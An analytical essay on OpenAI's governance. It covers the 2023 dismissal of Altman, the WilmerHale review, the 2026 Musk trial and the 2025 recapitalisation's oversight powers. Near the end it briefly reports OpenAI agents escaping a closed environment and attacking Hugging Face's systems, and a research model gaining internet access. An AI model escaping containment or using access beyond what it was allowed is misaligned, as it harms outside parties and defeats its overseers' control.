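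Several witnesses contradicted Altman's description of himself. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported Murati's testimony that he had "undermined" her and did not always tell the truth. DW reported that Molo cited seven former OpenAI officials who had called Altman untrustworthy, and a former director who had described a "toxic culture of lying". Molo chose testimony that helped his client, and some of these witnesses had learned of the incidents from one another, but they had worked closely with Altman and were speaking under oath.

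The documents don't settle it either. In the passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Farrow and Marantz say they found no "smoking gun" in Sutskever's memos or in the notes Dario Amodei kept from his years at OpenAI. They describe an accumulation of small alleged deceptions, such as offering two people the same job. They also report that after the dismissal the directors pressed Altman on a call to acknowledge a pattern of deception, and that he replied, "I can't change my personality." Altman told the reporters he didn't remember this. The remark would hardly have reassured directors deciding whether he could change, though it isn't a confession.

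The verdict did not resolve the matter. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the jury sided with OpenAI and that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims. OpenAI won because Musk had sued too late under the statute of limitations, according to The American Lawyer (2026). The case also concerned promises that Altman and Brockman had allegedly made to Musk in 2017 and 2018, not what Altman told his directors years later.

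### Independence

Before WilmerHale reached any conclusions, lawyers saw more than one purpose in its work. James Park, a professor of corporate law, expected the firm to help the new board make credible decisions, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probe Is WilmerHale Test After College President Debacle* (2023). Simon Gaugush, a former federal lawyer in private practice, pointed out that such investigations can also restore the faith of employees and investors. An inquiry can do both, but the two aims could conflict at OpenAI, where employees and investors had just fought to get Altman back and a finding against him would have unsettled them again.

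The special committee was also in an awkward position, because its members owed their seats to the reinstatement deal and then recommended that the board endorse Altman's return under that deal. At the trial, Molo questioned Altman about vetting the new board with Nadella's approval. Taylor's start-up, Sierra, and D'Angelo's company, Quora, both ran chatbots that relied partly on OpenAI's technology, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI has 'full confidence' in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*.

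None of this proves that the committee steered the result, and D'Angelo's support counts in the review's favour. He had received the Sutskever memo and voted to dismiss Altman, but still joined the board's unanimous declaration of confidence. Perhaps the lawyers persuaded him, or he may have decided that OpenAI could not survive a second dismissal, whatever the evidence showed.

One person whom WilmerHale had interviewed told the *Washington Post* that the firm offered no way to share information confidentially. To Mowshowitz, this suggested that the committee was "not so interested in finding wrongdoing". The claim about confidentiality comes from a single anonymous source. The pseudonymous writer Gwern had heard the same thing, but possibly from the same person. If it is true, it matters a good deal, because many of the witnesses were employees answering questions about their serving chief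 executive.

Murati's experience shows how exposed such a witness could be. Shortly before the review ended, the *New York Times* reported that she had approached directors with complaints about Altman. She told her staff that she had "never reached out to the board" and had only answered directors who contacted her. Hagey's account, in which Sutskever sent Toner to Murati, largely supports her. Murati still felt the need to add that she had fought the dismissal "aggressively". Staff less senior than a chief technology officer had even more reason to be careful. However, the lawyers could also read the company's documents and interview directors who no longer worked with Altman.

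### The missing report

Farrow and Marantz found that WilmerHale never wrote a report and that its lawyers delivered their findings in oral briefings. In 2024 many people had assumed that a full report existed and that OpenAI was withholding it. OpenAI released only an 800-word press release. In *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman's 'unconstrained' relationship with the truth*, an interview about the article, Farrow contrasted this with the firm's investigations of Enron and WorldCom, which led to published reports hundreds of pages long. He said that many of the legal experts he spoke to found the absence of a written report extraordinary.

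Enron and WorldCom are imperfect comparisons, since both were listed companies that had collapsed amid accounting fraud. A private organisation doesn't normally publish its lawyers' advice. It also has a legal reason to avoid writing findings down, because an opponent in a lawsuit may be able to demand the document. In March 2024 OpenAI faced Musk's lawsuit and the Securities and Exchange Commission's inquiry. In the published summary, the directors defended themselves by saying that they had given WilmerHale "the resources and authority necessary to conduct a comprehensive review", and that the special committee knew the findings when it declared its confidence in Altman.

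That defence works better for the directors who heard the briefings than for those who joined later. Altman told the *New Yorker* he believed that every director who joined after his reinstatement had received the briefings. A person with direct knowledge called this "an absolute, outright lie". The source is anonymous, and Altman stated only a belief, so he could have been wrong without lying. But a written report would have made the dispute easy to settle. Without one, a new director has to rely on colleagues' memories of what the lawyers told them.

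The scope of the inquiry is also disputed. According to Mowshowitz's paraphrase of the article, Altman got Taylor and Summers to limit it to possible crimes and to look for a way to "acquit" him. In its published summary, OpenAI described a much wider examination of management and governance. The lawyers may have looked widely while the committee cared mainly about whether they had found anything criminal, but outsiders cannot check this without a record of what the lawyers examined and concluded. Some of OpenAI's directors told Farrow and Marantz that continuing doubts about the review could lead to what one director called "a need for another investigation".

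## What the episode showed about nonprofit oversight

Hagey thinks OpenAI's structure made a crisis like the one in November 2023 likely. On 6 May 2025, the day after OpenAI gave up a plan to free its business from nonprofit control, she told Keen On America that Altman's dismissal had shown that a for-profit company underneath a nonprofit "doesn't hold". She said the two would collide at some point, and that the collision in 2023 had nearly destroyed the company. She explained that OpenAI needs enormous sums for computing power, that investors want some say over how their money is used, and that Altman is the person who persuades them to invest. If he had gone, she said, "all of the funders would go away".

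At least one of her forecasts looks wrong. She expected continued nonprofit control to make it "a lot harder" for OpenAI to raise money. The company was worth about $300 billion when she spoke. A year later it was worth $852 billion (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). The test is imperfect because OpenAI had meanwhile removed the cap on investors' profits. Investors may also have paid so much because they didn't expect the nonprofit to use its control.

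### What a board needs

To restrain a company, a board needs the legal authority to give orders and replace people. It also needs reliable information about what the company is doing, including from people the chief executive doesn't control. And after the board uses its authority, it must still have enough staff, money and computing power to pursue the mission.

The 2023 board had legal authority but poor information, as the directors said when they dismissed Altman. They said his lack of candour was hindering the board's "ability to exercise its responsibilities", in a passage Fan and Nguyen quote in a law journal article. Toner testified about a pattern of behaviour that included "his resistance of board oversight", Ortutay and O'Brien reported. McCauley described "repeated crisis events" and growing doubts about whether the nonprofit was meaningfully overseeing the business, just as the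 stakes for safety "were going to get a lot higher", according to The Mendocino Voice. Both women were defending their decision to dismiss Altman, but McCauley was also admitting that a board she sat on might not have been doing its job.

The directors eventually got better information, but only because Sutskever and Murati chose to give it to them. By 21 November, the directors had come to believe that they could not survive the consequences of acting on it.

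### The structural argument

Matt Levine, a Bloomberg columnist, made the argument on the Monday after the dismissal. As Fortune (2023) quoted him, the board could keep running OpenAI forever as a legal matter, but there would be little point "if everyone quits to join Sam Altman at Microsoft". Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. The board could dismiss Altman.
2. Staff and capital could leave with him.
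3. What remained could not pursue the mission.
4. So the board could not use its power to dismiss him.

The board's right to dismiss Altman is not in serious dispute. The staff letter and Microsoft's job offers made the threat of a mass departure credible, though nobody knows how many people would have left.

It is harder to say whether what remained could have pursued the mission. OpenAI's 2020 certificate of incorporation allowed the nonprofit to pursue its mission by funding AI research as well as doing it, and by supporting research on safety policy. In *OpenAI*, a November 2025 podcast episode from 80,000 Hours, the host reads out the text. A small organisation could do some of this work. Rosie Campbell, the former safety employee, told the court that OpenAI needed large amounts of computing power for its commercial products but that this was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission".

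By 2019, OpenAI's founders had decided that donations could not pay for the mission, according to Chicago Booth's *Profit or Purpose?*. If the board had refused to give in, the researchers would have continued their work at Microsoft, with no nonprofit board above them. For a director who cared only about the mission, this was a better reason to give in than OpenAI's survival as a company.

The conclusion is still too strong. The directors used their power, and they got an investigation and a board that excluded Altman for a few months. But they could not make the dismissal last while nearly all the staff opposed it, so in practice the employees could veto the removal of the chief executive.

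### Haste, silence and poor preparation

A rival explanation is that the board had enough power but wasted it. At the time, a commentary from the business school IMD described "an air of desperate amateurishness" in the affair. Mowshowitz wrote on his blog, thezvi, that Altman won "because the opposition played badly". WilmerHale's criticism of the rushed process also supports this view.

A better-prepared board could have told Murati its reasons before making her interim chief executive, and found a permanent successor in advance. On the Friday it could have given the staff some examples of Altman's conduct and promised that the tender offer would go ahead. Any of these steps would have made people less likely to leave. The structural argument therefore depends on a threat of departures that better execution might have reduced.

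Mowshowitz believes that OpenAI "could easily have moved forward with a different CEO" if Altman "had not threatened to blow up OpenAI". By adding that condition, he concedes much of the structural argument. If a chief executive can defeat the board by threatening to take the company apart, the board's power is weak however well it prepares. Some preparation was also risky. If the directors had consulted Nadella or more of the executives, Altman might have heard about the plan and organised against it before they could vote.

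The structural explanation would look much stronger if most of the people who signed the staff letter would have done so even after reading the Sutskever memo. If many would have held back, the board's silence would deserve more of the blame. We can't settle this from how the staff behaved later. The allegations have since become public and Altman is still chief executive, but Hagey told Keen On America that many of the more safety-focused employees left after the dismissal or "were kind of pushed out". The people who stayed are therefore a poor guide to what the whole staff would have done in 2023.

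Microsoft's internal messages might show whether Nadella would have accepted another chief executive if the directors had given him notice and reasons. The best evidence would come from a case in which a well-prepared board dismissed a popular chief executive at another company that depended just as heavily on outside money.

On the present evidence, the board probably lost so quickly and completely because it handled the dismissal badly, but OpenAI's structure also left it little room for error. The directors of an ordinary company can handle a dismissal badly and still have the support of the shareholders, who own the business and may invest more in it. OpenAI's directors had no comparable group behind them.

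### Self-governance and outside regulation

In a May 2024 article for *The Economist*, Toner and McCauley stood by their decision to remove Altman and argued that AI companies can't be trusted to govern themselves and that third parties must regulate them, Business Insider reported. Unlike the 2023 board, a regulator would keep its staff and budget even if everyone at OpenAI resigned. But it would still need reliable information, which may be even harder to get from outside the company.

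Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine that they did not accept Toner and McCauley's account of events. They wrote that WilmerHale had carefully considered what the two women told it, and that they had found Altman "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues" in six months of nearly daily contact. This first-hand evidence deserves some weight. But directors can't easily notice what nobody tells them, and Altman had every reason to be careful with a new board while his conduct was under investigation. Even if he was completely candid with them, that would be little evidence of whether AI companies in general can govern themselves.

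Later events gave Toner and McCauley some support. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn the nonprofit into a minority shareholder that would run charitable programmes in fields such as health care and education. The nonprofit's board still controlled the business and could have rejected the plan, but it was the attorneys general of California and Delaware who forced OpenAI to abandon it, after a public campaign and while Musk was suing to stop the conversion. Hagey said the failed conversion "just shows the limits of Sam's power".

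### The expert evidence and the verdict

At the trial in May 2026, Musk's lawyers called David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who had also run a nonprofit with more than a thousand employees. He told the jury that nonprofit directors oversee managers on behalf of the mission, and that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is an especially important part of that job. If they conclude that the chief executive isn't advancing the mission, they may properly dismiss him.

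Molo, Musk's lawyer, then asked Schizer to assume certain facts, including that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others it didn't need one. Schizer said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, because safety is a core part of OpenAI's mission.

Schizer, who was paid $1,500 an hour, was giving his opinion on Molo's version of the facts. Directors who agreed with him could still have responded in different ways, and his answer does not show that a dismissal could have succeeded.

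Schizer also criticised Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI in 2023 and OpenAI's 2025 recapitalisation. He thought the nonprofit had given up significant value in both deals without properly assessing what it received in return. In cross-examination, OpenAI's lawyer Randall Jackson attacked his lack of expertise in AI and his inability to value OpenAI's intellectual property. Schizer replied that he didn't need to understand AI to know what a nonprofit board's duties are.

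Jackson's main point was that the nonprofit's stake was now worth an estimated $200 billion. He asked whether there was any part of its mission that OpenAI lacked the money to pursue. Schizer answered that it could have had more. Jackson had a good point about the nonprofit's wealth, but a large stake doesn't prove that the nonprofit got a fair price, and it is even weaker evidence that the nonprofit can control the company. 80,000 Hours' episode notes reported that the attorneys general had hired their own financial advisers to confirm that the 2025 terms were fair.

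The jury never had to decide between them, because on 18 May 2026 it found that Musk had sued too late. The judge had also dismissed a claim for breach of fiduciary duty a year earlier. OpenAI's victory therefore doesn't show that its board had governed the nonprofit properly, and a defeat on these claims would not have shown whether nonprofit control can work.

### What the 2025 recapitalisation repaired

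OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025, on terms the two attorneys general had negotiated. The business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the business and a warrant that entitles it to more shares if OpenAI's value rises tenfold within 15 years.

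The Foundation has less legal authority than the 2023 board, which could order the business to do anything. It instead holds special Class N shares, which let it appoint and remove the company's directors, though two-thirds of the other investors can also remove a director. If the Foundation wanted a new chief executive, it would presumably have to act through the company's board and replace any directors who refused.

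In May 2025, the 80,000 Hours episode *Don't believe OpenAI's "nonprofit" spin* warned that directors chosen by the nonprofit would still owe duties to profit-seeking shareholders. The October terms partly address this objection by putting the mission ahead of profit in the company's certificate of incorporation, but only on matters of safety and security.

The Foundation has a Safety and Security Committee, which can order the company to reduce a risk and halt the release of a model. Its four original members included D'Angelo, the only director who voted to dismiss Altman in 2023 and then kept his seat. Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who had campaigned against OpenAI's earlier plan, told 80,000 Hours that the team was quite good. But he thought it would be "a big failure mode" if four volunteer directors had to do the work without their own staff.

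The new terms should also keep the Foundation better informed. The company must give it information and access to employees, so its directors no longer have to wait for an executive to approach them in private. The attorneys general can meet the Foundation's board twice a year and senior staff four times a year. They must also receive 21 days' notice of changes that could weaken their supervision, and they can sue if OpenAI breaks the agreements. They do not depend on OpenAI's investors or employees, so they can enforce the terms when the directors might feel they have to give way.

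The recapitalisation did least to help the Foundation survive the consequences of using its power. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a *New York Times* report on a tax filing that valued the Foundation's interest in OpenAI at about $167 billion at the end of 2025, including $26.8 billion in rights to further shares. The Foundation had begun that year with about $14 million on hand. But almost all of its new wealth is in OpenAI, so a decision that wrecked the company would ruin the Foundation too.

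Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, pointed out that the Class N shares let the Foundation control the company's board even if it sells its entire 26% stake. Bracy, who campaigned for California to step in, thinks this raises questions for the Securities and Exchange Commission. It could also help oversight, because a Foundation that had sold some of its shares could risk a fall in OpenAI's value without risking its own future.

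Selling shares would not stop staff from leaving, however. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology now last until 2032, even if OpenAI achieves artificial general intelligence, so Microsoft could still offer departing researchers a place to continue much of the same work. Microsoft may need them less than before, since it has been building its own AI capabilities as a "lifeboat", according to TWiT's recap of its interview with Hagey.

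### How OpenAI has used the new powers

The latest published figure for the Foundation's stake is 26%, from October 2025. At the $852 billion valuation reported during the trial, 26% would have been worth about $221 billion, more than Jackson's estimate of $200 billion. New investment may have diluted the stake, but both valuations are rough.

Nine of the Foundation's 11 board members also sit on the company's board, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the first year of the California agreement. Two finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards in July 2026. The two who serve only the Foundation are Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. The agreement required a second Foundation-only director within a year, and Christiano joined on 9 September, about six weeks before the deadline.

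Shared directors should know the company well. But they are also supposed to overrule it when safety requires, which for most of them would mean overruling a board they sit on. Hagey thought in May 2025 that Altman was in charge as long as he sat on the nonprofit's board and the nonprofit chose the company's directors. But he has one vote among 11, so the others could outvote him, as four directors did in 2023.

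The review also lists financial conflicts. About two months after the agreement, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo all held personal stakes. These stakes don't show that the contract was bad, but D'Angelo's position is awkward because he was also one of the four original members of the committee that can halt releases.

Christiano's appointment is the clearest sign that the Foundation has added independent expertise. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He joined the Safety and Security Committee and asked the world to judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

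There is little evidence yet by that standard. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a closed environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. California's attorney general is investigating. The incident exposed a possible gap in the committee's powers. The committee can halt a model's release, but that may be too late if the model causes harm before then. It can demand other safety measures, but it isn't clear how far it can intervene in training.

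OpenAI said in November that it had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. It isn't publicly clear whether the committee ordered the pause, approved it or heard about it afterwards. If management chose to stop, the pause shows that OpenAI could tolerate stopping for eleven days. The pause would be much stronger evidence of the Foundation's power if the committee had ordered it against management's wishes and the company had obeyed.
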